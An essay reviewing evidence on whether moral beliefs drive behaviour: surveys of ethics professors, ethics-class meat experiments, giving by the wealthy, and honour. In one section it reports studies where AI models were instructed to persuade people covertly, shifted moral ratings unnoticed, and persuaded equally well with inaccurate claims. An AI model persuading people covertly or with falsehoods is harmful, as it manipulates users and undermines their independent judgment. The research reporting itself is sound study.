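Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight issues: membership of academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and answering surveys honestly. For most of these, the professors first rated an action on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", and later reported what they did.

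| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate none in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated not being a registered organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Were registered organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but the groups did not differ significantly in what they had eaten at their last evening meal. More ethicists said they ate no mammal meat at all. People in every group seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate it at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with an expected 14% at most.

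The survey was too small to show that the ethicists' opinions made no difference to their diets. In the whole sample, 27% of the people who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of everyone else. The share who called eating meat bad was 41 points higher among ethicists than among non-philosophers. If opinion caused the whole 20-point gap in meat eating, the share who had eaten meat would be about eight points lower among ethicists (0.41 × 20). The actual difference was eight points (37% of ethicists and 45% of non-philosophers), which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a survey of this size. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect of opinion on diet. But the other philosophers condemned meat less often than the ethicists and ate slightly less of it, so opinion can't be the only influence. Of the ethicists who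 called eating meat bad, 27% had still eaten it at their last evening meal.

Ethicists also had stricter views about charity. Only 9% thought a typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Ethicists who named a figure said a typical professor should give 5.9% of income on average, compared with 4.8% in the other groups. Yet ethicists who gave reported giving 3.7%, almost the same as professors outside philosophy (3.6%) and more than other philosophers (2.6%).

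Schwitzgebel and Rust also tested generosity directly. They promised half of the people they contacted that they would donate $10 to a charity of the person's choice if the person returned a completed questionnaire. Among ethicists, 59% replied with or without the promise. Only the non-ethicist philosophers, who had reported giving the least, were detectably more likely to reply when promised the donation (67% instead of 59%).

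Between 85% and 90% of each group rated regular voting as good, and all three groups voted about 1.1 times a year, according to state records. Ethicists who thought more highly of voting also voted more often (a correlation of 0.36), while among professors outside philosophy, opinion and turnout were unrelated (0.01). But ethicists' turnout was the same as everyone else's, both on average and in how much it varied. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore think the simplest explanation for the correlation is that ethicists adjust their opinions to fit habits they already have, rather than act on them more consistently.

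Since people may exaggerate their own virtues, the two researchers also tested some behaviour directly. They sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59% and other professors 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 122 professors who had claimed to answer every student email and had received three of these, only 31% answered all three. Some explained afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

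Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compile 18 measures of moral behavior, including whether philosophers pay their conference fees, let doors slam during talks and leave rubbish behind. Ethicists did clearly worse than other philosophers on one measure, which concerned library books. Among books that were off the shelf in academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. Across the 17 measures that Schwitzgebel and Rust could combine, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

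One research group did all of this work, but others have since repeated the survey elsewhere. Among 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists judged more strictly and reported doing less. On some other issues, ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors outside philosophy, so studying ethics does not simply make people stricter. A survey in mainland China, answered by 368 of 4,482 professors, also found few differences between ethicists and others.

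### Why strict opinions might not show in behaviour

These surveys compare different people and don't track anyone through a change of opinion, so their results could have several explanations besides weak motives.

Schwitzgebel and Rust consider the possibility that ethicists would behave worse than average if they had never studied ethics. Perhaps people with unreliable moral feelings take up the subject to compensate, and reflection brings their behavior up to the level of their colleagues'. The survey would then fail to detect a real benefit of studying ethics. Alternatively, ethicists may reflect no more than anyone else on their own daily choices, such as whether to call their mothers, even while they are lecturing on Kant's view of lying.

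About 58% of those contacted replied, and they may also be unrepresentative, since state records show that they voted somewhat more often than those who did not reply. If conscientious people are more likely to fill in questionnaires, all three groups would look better than they are, and real differences between them might be harder to see.

Another problem is what people meant by "bad". On the nine-point scale, 5 stood for "morally neutral" and 3 for "somewhat morally bad". The ethicists' average rating for eating meat was 4.0, so many of the 60% who called it bad must have thought it only slightly bad. Someone who thinks this can also think the pleasure or convenience of a meal is reason enough to eat it. If she eats it, she is doing what she thinks best, so she is neither an amoralist nor weak-willed. The survey had no question about whether eating meat was wrong all things considered.

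Groups may also use the scale differently. When asked about stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest, 92% of the professors outside philosophy chose the worst possible rating, but only 74% of the ethicists did. Schwitzgebel and Rust suspect that philosophers reserve that rating for more serious wrongs because they are used to discussing hypothetical murders, rather than that ethicists are more relaxed about theft.

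### Experiments in ethics classes

To find out whether a change of opinion changes behaviour, researchers have to try to change some people's opinions and compare how those people behave with how others do. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a test of this kind with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Peter Singer, a philosopher well known for arguing against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected students who studied the question to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected any difference to be too small to detect.

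About half of the students read an article in which James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an optional short film. The other half did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

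The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. To leave out most snacks and drinks, they looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99. Among students who had studied meat, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among the other students, it stayed at 52%. The researchers saw no sign that the effect faded in the following weeks, but they had too few late purchases to be sure.

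The results call for caution. Assignment to the two groups was only partly random. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians, so students may have been copying someone they liked. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and in both groups just 10% of those students chose something without meat.

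A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), removed some of these doubts. The researchers taught the same article to 730 students, this time with teaching assistants who had a variety of diets. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. At the end of the session, 39% anonymously pledged to avoid such meat for the next 24 hours. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, but stayed level in a comparison group of 226 students who had not taken the classes. However, the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, and the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from following anyone for longer.

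Half of the students in this second study watched a film with footage from factory farms. It made no difference to their opinions, but it may have made them cut their meat purchases more, although there were too few receipts to be confident. Such an effect would roughly fit Kauppinen's view that moral intuitions motivate by their nature and moral beliefs do not.

The evidence covering the longest period comes from a trial by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College in California. Some economics classes heard a lecture of about 50 minutes on how meat production affects the climate and on the health benefits of eating less meat, while others heard one on an unrelated topic. According to The Vegan Society's summary of the trial in *Eating to Save the Planet*, students who heard the lecture on meat became 4.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal containing it.

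Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that meat purchases slowly returned to about their old level by the end of the first year. The Vegan Society reports that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained significant for the whole academic year. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), which covers more than 100,000 meals, reports a reduction of 5.6 points with no sign of reversal, which supports the more optimistic account. This is impressive for a single lecture, but students might have changed their diets for their own health, so it isn't clear how much of the change was morally motivated.

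### How far opinion and behaviour moved together

In the two ethics-class studies, behaviour changed on average about as much as if every newly convinced student had acted fully on her new opinion. Opinion seems to have moved about twice as far as behaviour, by 14 points against 7 in the first study and 17 against 9 in the second, but the first figure in each pair is a share of students and the second is a share of purchases. A newly convinced student can only give up the meat she would otherwise have bought. If 14 in every 100 students had changed their minds and stopped buying meat altogether, the share of purchases containing it would have fallen by 14% of the initial 52%, or about 7 points. The gap is therefore not directly comparable to the one in the experiments on intentions, in which behaviour changed less than people's plans did.

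In the receipts of 133 students who made at least five larger purchases after the class, the researchers found only two clear vegetarians, and only one of them had bought meat before. Many students seem instead to have cut down a little, and they weren't reliably the ones who had been persuaded. Students who agreed more strongly that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought less of it, but the correlation was only −0.13. Even for students who said they planned to avoid it, the correlation was just −0.22.

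Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest several ways in which a class could change what people buy without changing what they believe. A student who already thought that eating meat was wrong might decide to choose the vegetarian dish at lunch the next day. Another might decide to eat less meat for non-ethical reasons. A third might form no opinion or plan, but find ham a little less appetising. Rough measurement may also partly explain why the correlation is weak, since one answer on a seven-point scale and a few campus receipts are poor measures of a person's convictions and diet.

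These results are also hard to reconcile with the findings on ethics professors, who have known the arguments much longer with so little visible effect on their behavior. Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two explanations. Professors may largely behave as their colleagues do, whatever they come to believe, whereas a class can change a student's idea of how the people around her behave. Or the professors may have made all their changes as undergraduates and now be set in their ways. The explanations are compatible, and neither has much direct evidence.

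The students who studied charity had a less encouraging response. Asked whether they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, they agreed less than the other students did (−0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have resented the challenge, or they may have understood better than the others what the sacrifice would involve, since Singer's idea of a luxury includes spending $200 a month in restaurants. Nobody measured whether they gave any money away, but it is plausible that an argument works better when acting on it requires less sacrifice. The students in Jalil's trial had an especially easy choice. As Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* points out, the college always offered plant-based meals at the same price as meals with meat.

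### Conversations with AI

AI models can talk individually with millions of people, far more than the few hundred students a single class can reach. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how such conversations affect behaviour. In them, 14,779 British adults chatted in writing with an AI model for about seven minutes. Some discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Others talked to a model instructed to persuade them, without revealing that aim, to sign a real petition, for example for better treatment of mother pigs or for electoral reform. Signing required entering their name and email address on another website.

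The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more favourable to the petitions, but larger effects on opinion did not reliably come with larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

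The correlations compare types of conversation, not individual people, so they do not show that a person's opinion has no influence on what she does. Suppose that one strategy changes twice as many minds as another, but both lead equally many people to sign. Under either strategy, people who changed their minds could still be much more likely to sign than those who didn't. The correlations are also imprecise, because with only eight strategies to compare, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. And the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relation with opinion harder to find.

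In the same experiments, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign the petition. Helping them plan when and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points, as did leading them through a series of small commitments, at 20.6. The best results came from letting the model choose among all the techniques. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas signing increased mostly among those who had.

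Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people who, like the engineer, already agreed but had not acted. A few minutes of encouragement got some of them to act. This gives some hope that AI could help people live up to their beliefs, but it also means that we can learn little from these experiments about people whose beliefs have just changed.

Signing a petition requires only a little time and privacy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which people were asked for money. Participants had a written conversation with an AI model or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave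 about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Canvassers may persuade less well in writing than in speech, but the difference between them and the AI is large.

When the researchers contacted the participants again about four and a half months later and offered them a new chance to donate, they could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. Changes in opinion also faded. In the same team's experiments on political questions, AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but the effect was only 1.9 points five to ten months later. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

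AI can also help with the written appeals that charities post online. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short posts by humans and by an AI model and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The AI's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with people's views of right and wrong than these experiments do. In it, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued that an act was worse than they thought if they had rated it below 5, and argued for leniency if they had rated it above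 5.

People changed their ratings in whichever direction the chatbot argued. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, the 47 people who returned had kept their new views, while ratings of cases they had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out another explanation for the shift, which is that extreme answers usually become less extreme when people repeat them. This might have produced some of the shift because the persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale.

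Their study was small and did not measure behaviour. It came closest by asking how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, but the effects on those answers were inconsistent. Someone who decides that nepotism is worse than she thought may or may not treat her own relatives differently. Two weeks is also a short time, given how much of the change in political opinions disappeared within months.

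### What a small act can show

Most of the behaviour in these experiments required little sacrifice, and much of it happened only once. A person who gives 21 pence of a £1 bonus shows that, at that moment, her motive to help is stronger than her wish to keep the 21 pence. Her gift doesn't show what she would do if helping required more money. If the engineer earned £60,000 a year, a tenth of her income would be £6,000, nearly 30,000 times as much as that gift. She would also be giving money she had earned and made plans for, rather than part of a bonus that had arrived minutes earlier.

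These results are better evidence of whether people have a moral motive than of how strong it is. They count against the idea that most people are amoralists, since many will do something for strangers when a stranger or a machine makes the case for it. But a very weak motive would be enough to produce these results. An argument that persuaded everyone to give a few pence would look like a complete success in such an experiment, even though almost none of the world's money would change hands.

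Some evidence suggests that effects shrink as the request grows, even within this narrow range. Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants in their petition experiments earn money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Clicks and signatures aren't directly comparable, but these figures give little support to the idea that a seven-minute conversation can bring about large sacrifices.

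The studies of meat are better evidence about lasting change, because students face the choice again at every meal. Their lunches stayed slightly different for three years, which suggests that a new opinion or plan can become a habit. It helped that each choice was easy and that an alternative was always on the menu. Even people with weak motives may do the right thing for years if it is about as easy as choosing another dish. Giving up half of one's fortune is harder, and experiments with pocket money can't show how people would respond to such a demand. A more informative study would follow people for years after an argument had changed their minds about something expensive, and would check their bank records rather than rely on what they say.

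### Changing behaviour without changing beliefs

Several of these findings suggest that people's behaviour can change while their beliefs stay the same. Some of the strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tried had no significant effect on opinions, yet every one raised signing by at least 16 points. Such strategies may help people who already agree about what is right to act on it.

But the same methods also work for other purposes. Teng's chatbot could make people stricter about one case and more lenient about another in the same sitting. Participants found it no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they had not noticed its influence. In the experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also barely more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of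 its claims were false. If people agree because the same systems persuaded them all, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Behaviour that comes from persuasion alone may also last only if the persuasion is repeated. The donors to Save the Children had the chance to give again months after their conversation, and by then the researchers could no longer detect any effect from it. Someone with a lasting wish to do what is right could have given again without another conversation. If people lack that wish, whoever controls the AI has to keep asking them, and has to want the right things.

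## Whether great wealth leaves room for altruism

Someone who would give up only a few cents to do good today might still give away most of a large fortune, because a rich enough person may run out of things she wants more. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this argument seriously in their Forethought essay. They expect advanced AI to make the people who decide how society goes millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Most people want things for themselves and also care somewhat about others, and their personal wants are usually easier to satisfy. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and a tenth is worth much less still. But the thousandth child a donor saves from malaria gains as much as the first did. If the donor cares as much about saving the thousandth child as the first, then above some level of wealth she will prefer giving the next dollar away to spending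 it on herself.

Mark Nau also argued, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, that once a person's next dollar should go to others, every dollar after it should too. Nau's reason was that anyone without astronomical wealth will keep finding opportunities about as good as the last. But Nau doubted that real people behave this way. In another comment, Nau described giving as something people consume for their own enjoyment, which fades with quantity like any other.

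In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reached a similarly hopeful conclusion for a different reason. He argued that people who care about the distant future will come to own more of it than people who don't, and that what they want for it is mostly altruistic. His argument does not rely on personal wants running out, and either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

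### A worked example

Suppose that the engineer spends *c* dollars on herself and gives *g* dollars away, and that her satisfaction is

ln(*c*) + *g*/1,000,000.

Because her utility from her own spending is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 pleases her as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion. When she spends *c* dollars on herself, one more dollar adds about 1/*c* to her utility, while giving that dollar away adds one millionth, however much she has already given. She therefore spends on herself until *c* reaches $1 million and gives away the rest.

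Someone with $50,000 might value a dollar spent on herself twenty times as much as a dollar given away, and so give nothing. With the same values, she would give away $9 million if she had $10 million, and 99.9% of her money if she had $1 billion. An observer who met her when she had $50,000 would mistake her for an amoralist.

If her altruism were weaker, she would start giving at a higher level of wealth, but she would still give away most of a large enough fortune. If giving counted for a thousandth as much, she would keep the first $1 billion and give 99.9% of $1 trillion. Her concern for others doesn't have to be linear either, as long as it fades more slowly than her personal wants. If the second term were √*g*/500, she would give about 5% of $50,000, 73% of $10 million and 97% of $1 billion.

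But suppose she also wants something for herself that never loses its appeal, and each dollar she spends on it is worth two millionths to her. She now spends $500,000 on ordinary comforts and the rest of her money on this new good. A dollar given away is still worth one millionth to her, which is always less than a dollar spent on herself, so she gives nothing however rich she is.

A third kind of person gives a fixed share. If her satisfaction is 0.95 ln(*c*) + 0.05 ln(*g*), where *c* is what she spends on herself and *g* is what she gives, the value of extra money falls off at the same rate for her moral aims as for her personal ones, and she gives 5% whether she is poor or rich. Someone who tithes out of habit would also give a fixed share, but without weighing the two kinds of aims against each other.

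| Wealth | Gift if only the moral aim is linear | Gift if a stronger personal want is also linear | Gift if she gives a fixed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| $10 million | $9 million | $0 | $500,000 |
| $1 billion | $999 million | $0 | $50 million |

All three people care about others to some extent. They differ little at $50,000 but enormously at $1 billion, so we can't learn from experiments with small sums which of these people we would be dealing with if everyone became rich.

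The example also exaggerates, because it treats both wants as linear, which means the engineer spends every spare dollar on the slightly stronger one. If the personal good were worth 0.99 millionths instead of two, the engineer would go back to giving away nearly everything. Real people seldom behave like this. Someone with two hobbies doesn't usually drop the one she enjoys slightly less, and a rich person who wanted both galaxies and justice might well pay for some of each.

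### Personal wants that may not run out

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people decide deliberately how to use resources, most will go to whichever preferences are satisfied most slowly as resources grow. But those preferences may have nothing to do with morality. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies or build shrines to themselves that benefit nobody else.

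Longer life seems to me the most plausible of these wants, since it needs no strange psychology.

A person may be unable to enjoy more than $1 million of comfort in a year and still want another year just like it. If technology let her buy extra years at a constant price, the amount she wanted to spend on herself would grow with the number of years she could buy. It would level off only if she cared less about her distant future than her near future, as most people seem to.

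Copies are a more doubtful case. Many people would regard a copy of themselves as somebody else, and might feel no more urge to pay for a thousand copies than for a thousand strangers. Status differs from both because it depends on what other people have. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If the rival feels the same way, the two could spend any amount of wealth without either gaining a lasting lead.

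New technology also creates new things to want, so a person who seems to have everything today has only what is now for sale. Nobody in 1700, however rich, could buy antibiotics or a flight to Australia.

Moral aims can also be fully met. A donor who wants to end extreme poverty will have no further use for her money once nobody is extremely poor. To go on giving, she needs an aim without a limit, such as creating ever more happy lives, and many people have no such aim. People can also have limitless aims without wanting to find out what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people with ideological preferences, who might spend whole galaxies on a cause. The first Alice would count as an altruist in the worked example, even though she gives to the food bank no matter what she learns.

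Nobody knows how many limitless wants would be moral ones. Few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. So if one person in a hundred were an altruist in their sense, about one in ten of those with roughly linear preferences would be. They also expect that wealth and long reflection could lead many more people to have linear preferences, including selfish linear preferences.

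### What rich people give now

Billionaires give away little of their wealth, though they would be giving away most of it if the hopeful argument already applied to today's fortunes. Moorhouse and MacAskill put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income and 0.3% of the wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this "weakly suggests" that even vastly greater wealth won't much increase the share that people give.

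The $50 billion is a rough estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a figure of $190 billion for gifts in 2022 by everyone with more than $30 million, and assign billionaires about a quarter of it because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give away the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the estimate can't show whether giving rises with wealth among the very rich, as it should if the hopeful argument is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite the 50 biggest American donors, who gave about $16 billion in 2024. About a third of all billionaires live in the United States, so a world total near $50 billion is believable, though some of those 50 donors aren't billionaires.

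The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and if we count only what they spend or give away, MacAskill and Moorhouse think gifts could make up 20 to 50% of it. A share that large would fit much better with the idea that their personal wants are running out. But the reinvested money will eventually be used too, and we can't tell from today's figures whether it will pay for gifts, inheritances or a longer life.

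An average also hides differences between people. If 6% of billionaires gave away their whole income and the rest gave nothing, the total would be the same as if every billionaire gave 6%. Actual giving seems to follow the first pattern to a large degree. MacKenzie Scott accounted for a third of the $19.2 billion in very large gifts that Americans made in one year, according to a headline in Fortune.

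Moorhouse and MacAskill report very little correlation, among people in general, between wealth and the proportion they give, and say that within rich countries it may even be negative. This seems to fit a fixed share better than a rising one. But the correlation compares different people. Those who give freely have less left, and those who care a lot about money may be better at getting it. The correlation therefore doesn't show what the engineer would do if she became a thousand times richer.

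Low giving by today's billionaires can't refute the hopeful argument, because they may not yet be rich enough for their altruism to make them give much. If the engineer divided *g* by 100 billion instead of one million, she would give nothing with $50 billion and 99% with $10 trillion. But if a larger fortune might always change the result, low giving today could never be evidence against the argument, and people's present behaviour couldn't be strong evidence for it either.

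The Giving Pledge should be informative, because many of its signers have become much richer since joining. If they were running out of things to want for themselves, they should now be giving a larger share of their wealth than before. Few of the living original signers have given away half, which counts against that prediction. But a fortune can grow even when its owner gives generously. Someone whose wealth grows by 10% a year, and who then gives away 5% of it, still ends each year about 4.5% richer. Also, while signers who plan to give at death are still alive, their finances will look much like those of people who never meant to give.

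### Pledges from people whom AI has made rich

People who become rich suddenly offer a better test, because researchers could compare what the same person gives before and after. Anthropic's founders and staff are now in this position. Canelakes lists what they and the company have promised, relying partly on estimates by the news site TechCrunch. The values are based on different share prices, so adding them together wouldn't give a meaningful total.

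| Promise | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable, with recipients undecided |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring |
| Company shares to match staff gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Tied to the staff's pledges |
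| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares are in a fund that the company owns, with no timetable for payments |

Much less money has reached people who need it. The company has promised $50 million through 2027 to a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, and the first $500,000 went to four local recipients, including a food bank. Pollard reports that two early investors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit last year so that they would not profit from it personally.

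Even a completed gift may take years to do any good. Some staff use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants when they choose, and the law sets no minimum annual payout for these funds. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy, but this widely shared estimate is of intended giving.

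The founders pledged a fixed share of their wealth, so the amount they keep grows as their wealth does. When they announced the pledge in January, Fortune cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, so keeping 20% would have left each with about $740 million. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion on average, and 20% of that is $4 billion. The engineer in the first column of the worked example would have kept the same sum as before and given away the whole increase. A percentage is simple to promise, however, and the founders are free to give more.

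According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to its own fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value grows above a set baseline. A share that can grow with wealth is closer to what the hopeful argument predicts, but the board can choose not to add to it, and the money belongs to a company rather than to a person who could spend it on herself.

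Giving costs staff unusually little because Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each that newer employees donate. In the worked example, a three-to-one match would make each dollar the engineer gave worth four millionths to her instead of one, so she would start giving at $250,000 rather than $1 million. Each dollar given would also be worth more to her than a dollar spent on the limitless personal good, which is worth two millionths. In that case, the match would take her from giving nothing to giving everything above $250,000. About half of the staff take part in the programme, but their pledges don't show what they would have given without the match.

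Anthropic's founders would also lose less power by giving away shares than one might expect. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a special share gives the founders together 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she holds at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had when the company went public. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and keep that say, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Even if a rich person's desire for influence has no limit, a large gift of shares need not conflict with it.

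These donors are also unrepresentative. Pollard recounts how Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good, long before they had fortunes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that many wealthy people, especially in the technology industry, now regard philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless". A billionaire who believes that may keep his money even if he cares about other people and has nothing left he wants to buy.

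### Whether patient altruists come to own more

Christiano's argument relies on altruists getting richer than other people, not on anyone becoming more generous as they get richer. Patient investors spend less of their returns, so their wealth grows faster. People who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. He thinks that in the long run, people's desires about their own near future will lose nearly all their influence.

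Suppose that altruists own 1% of all wealth and that everyone earns a 5% return each year. If the altruists reinvest all of their returns and everyone else spends four-fifths of theirs, the altruists' wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 1%. After about 118 years, the altruists own half of all wealth.

Christiano offers some reasons why this hasn't happened already. One is that people and animals rarely plan far ahead. Another is that values don't pass reliably from one generation to the next. Patient parents may have spendthrift children, and as a foundation hires new staff, its values drift back towards those of the population it hires from. Machines that could copy their values exactly would remove this obstacle, so he expects patience to matter much more once they exist.

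But the process favors patient people whatever their goals. Christiano observes that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself should both begin by acquiring as much as they can. Selection would eliminate the person who wants a new kitchen this year, but not the one who wants endless copies of himself. The argument from diminishing returns also fails for someone with that goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patient people may be serving a mistaken ideology.

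If an altruist gives away the 5% return on her wealth every year, her wealth stops growing and slowly shrinks relative to that of everyone who saves anything. To gain influence, she has to postpone her gifts, possibly for a century, and still be willing to make them at the end. The longer she waits, the more chances she has to change her mind, which is a serious risk for anyone whose will is weak.

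Christiano suspects that altruists would produce most of the value in the world even if they had only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that those people are happy. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, but says that readers with other values may disagree. If he is right, someone who gives a fixed 5% would do a great deal of good, and might achieve more by funding things jointly with others or by trading with people who are indifferent. But even if altruists with 1% of the resources created most of the value that anyone actually creates, the future could still be far from mostly great.

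When Christiano posted the essay on LessWrong, a reader objected that humans would have to build machines with stable, altruistic values before evolution changed those values, and that such machines might be too inefficient to survive competition from other kinds of minds and organisations. Christiano agreed that his essay had not addressed how values could shift in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would more likely than not manage this, but put the chance below 90%. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later reply, argues that even if people with such values gained disproportionate influence, it is unclear whether they would make the future go well.

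Patience also takes time to increase the altruists' share of wealth. In the example, the altruists who start with 1% own only about 1.5% after ten years. If people irreversibly settle the most important questions within those ten years, such as who owns distant galaxies or what rights digital minds have, the altruists will have almost no more say than they started with. Faster economic growth would help them only if it widened the gap between their growth rate and everyone else's. If AI raised both rates by the same factor, the gap would widen and the altruists' share would grow faster, but the important decisions would probably come sooner too.

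## How social pressure and law turn shared opinion into practice

Reputation, honour, law and outside force can move people who accept a moral conclusion but have little or no wish to act on it. If the engineer's colleagues all gave a tenth of their income and looked down on anyone who didn't, she might give to keep their good opinion. She might also give because she thinks of herself as someone who pays what she owes and would be ashamed to keep the money, even if nobody knew. Parliament could tax her. If her whole country refused to help, a stronger one could threaten it until it did.

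People who apply social pressure need a motive to do so, but applying it often takes much less effort or sacrifice than the behaviour it produces. Frowning at a colleague takes almost no effort, and a voter who supports a tax pays only her own share and knows that others will pay theirs. Weak moral motives might therefore sustain a rule that hardly anyone would have followed on their own.

### Honour as the missing motive

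The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that honour explains some of the fastest moral changes on record. He defined honour for Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. His cases include the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and Atlantic slavery. He says the arguments against all three were familiar long before the practices ended, so new arguments can't be the explanation. He attributes the changes to a shift in people's sense of honour.

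Duelling shows how social pressure can end a practice that law and moral criticism had not. *The Life of Honor* (Appiah, 2012) recounts that the Catholic Church condemned duelling in 1563, that it was illegal, and that Enlightenment critics thought it irrational because the outcome of a duel does not depend on who was in the wrong. British gentlemen still fought duels for about three centuries because their code required them to accept a proper challenge. They stopped when duelling no longer set them apart. Richard Cobden, a Liberal politician, recalled that the upper classes came to find it disgraceful once linen drapers' assistants took it up. In 1852, two members of parliament fought what is often said to be England's last duel. They and their seconds had to share the only cab from the station, and *The Times* mocked them.

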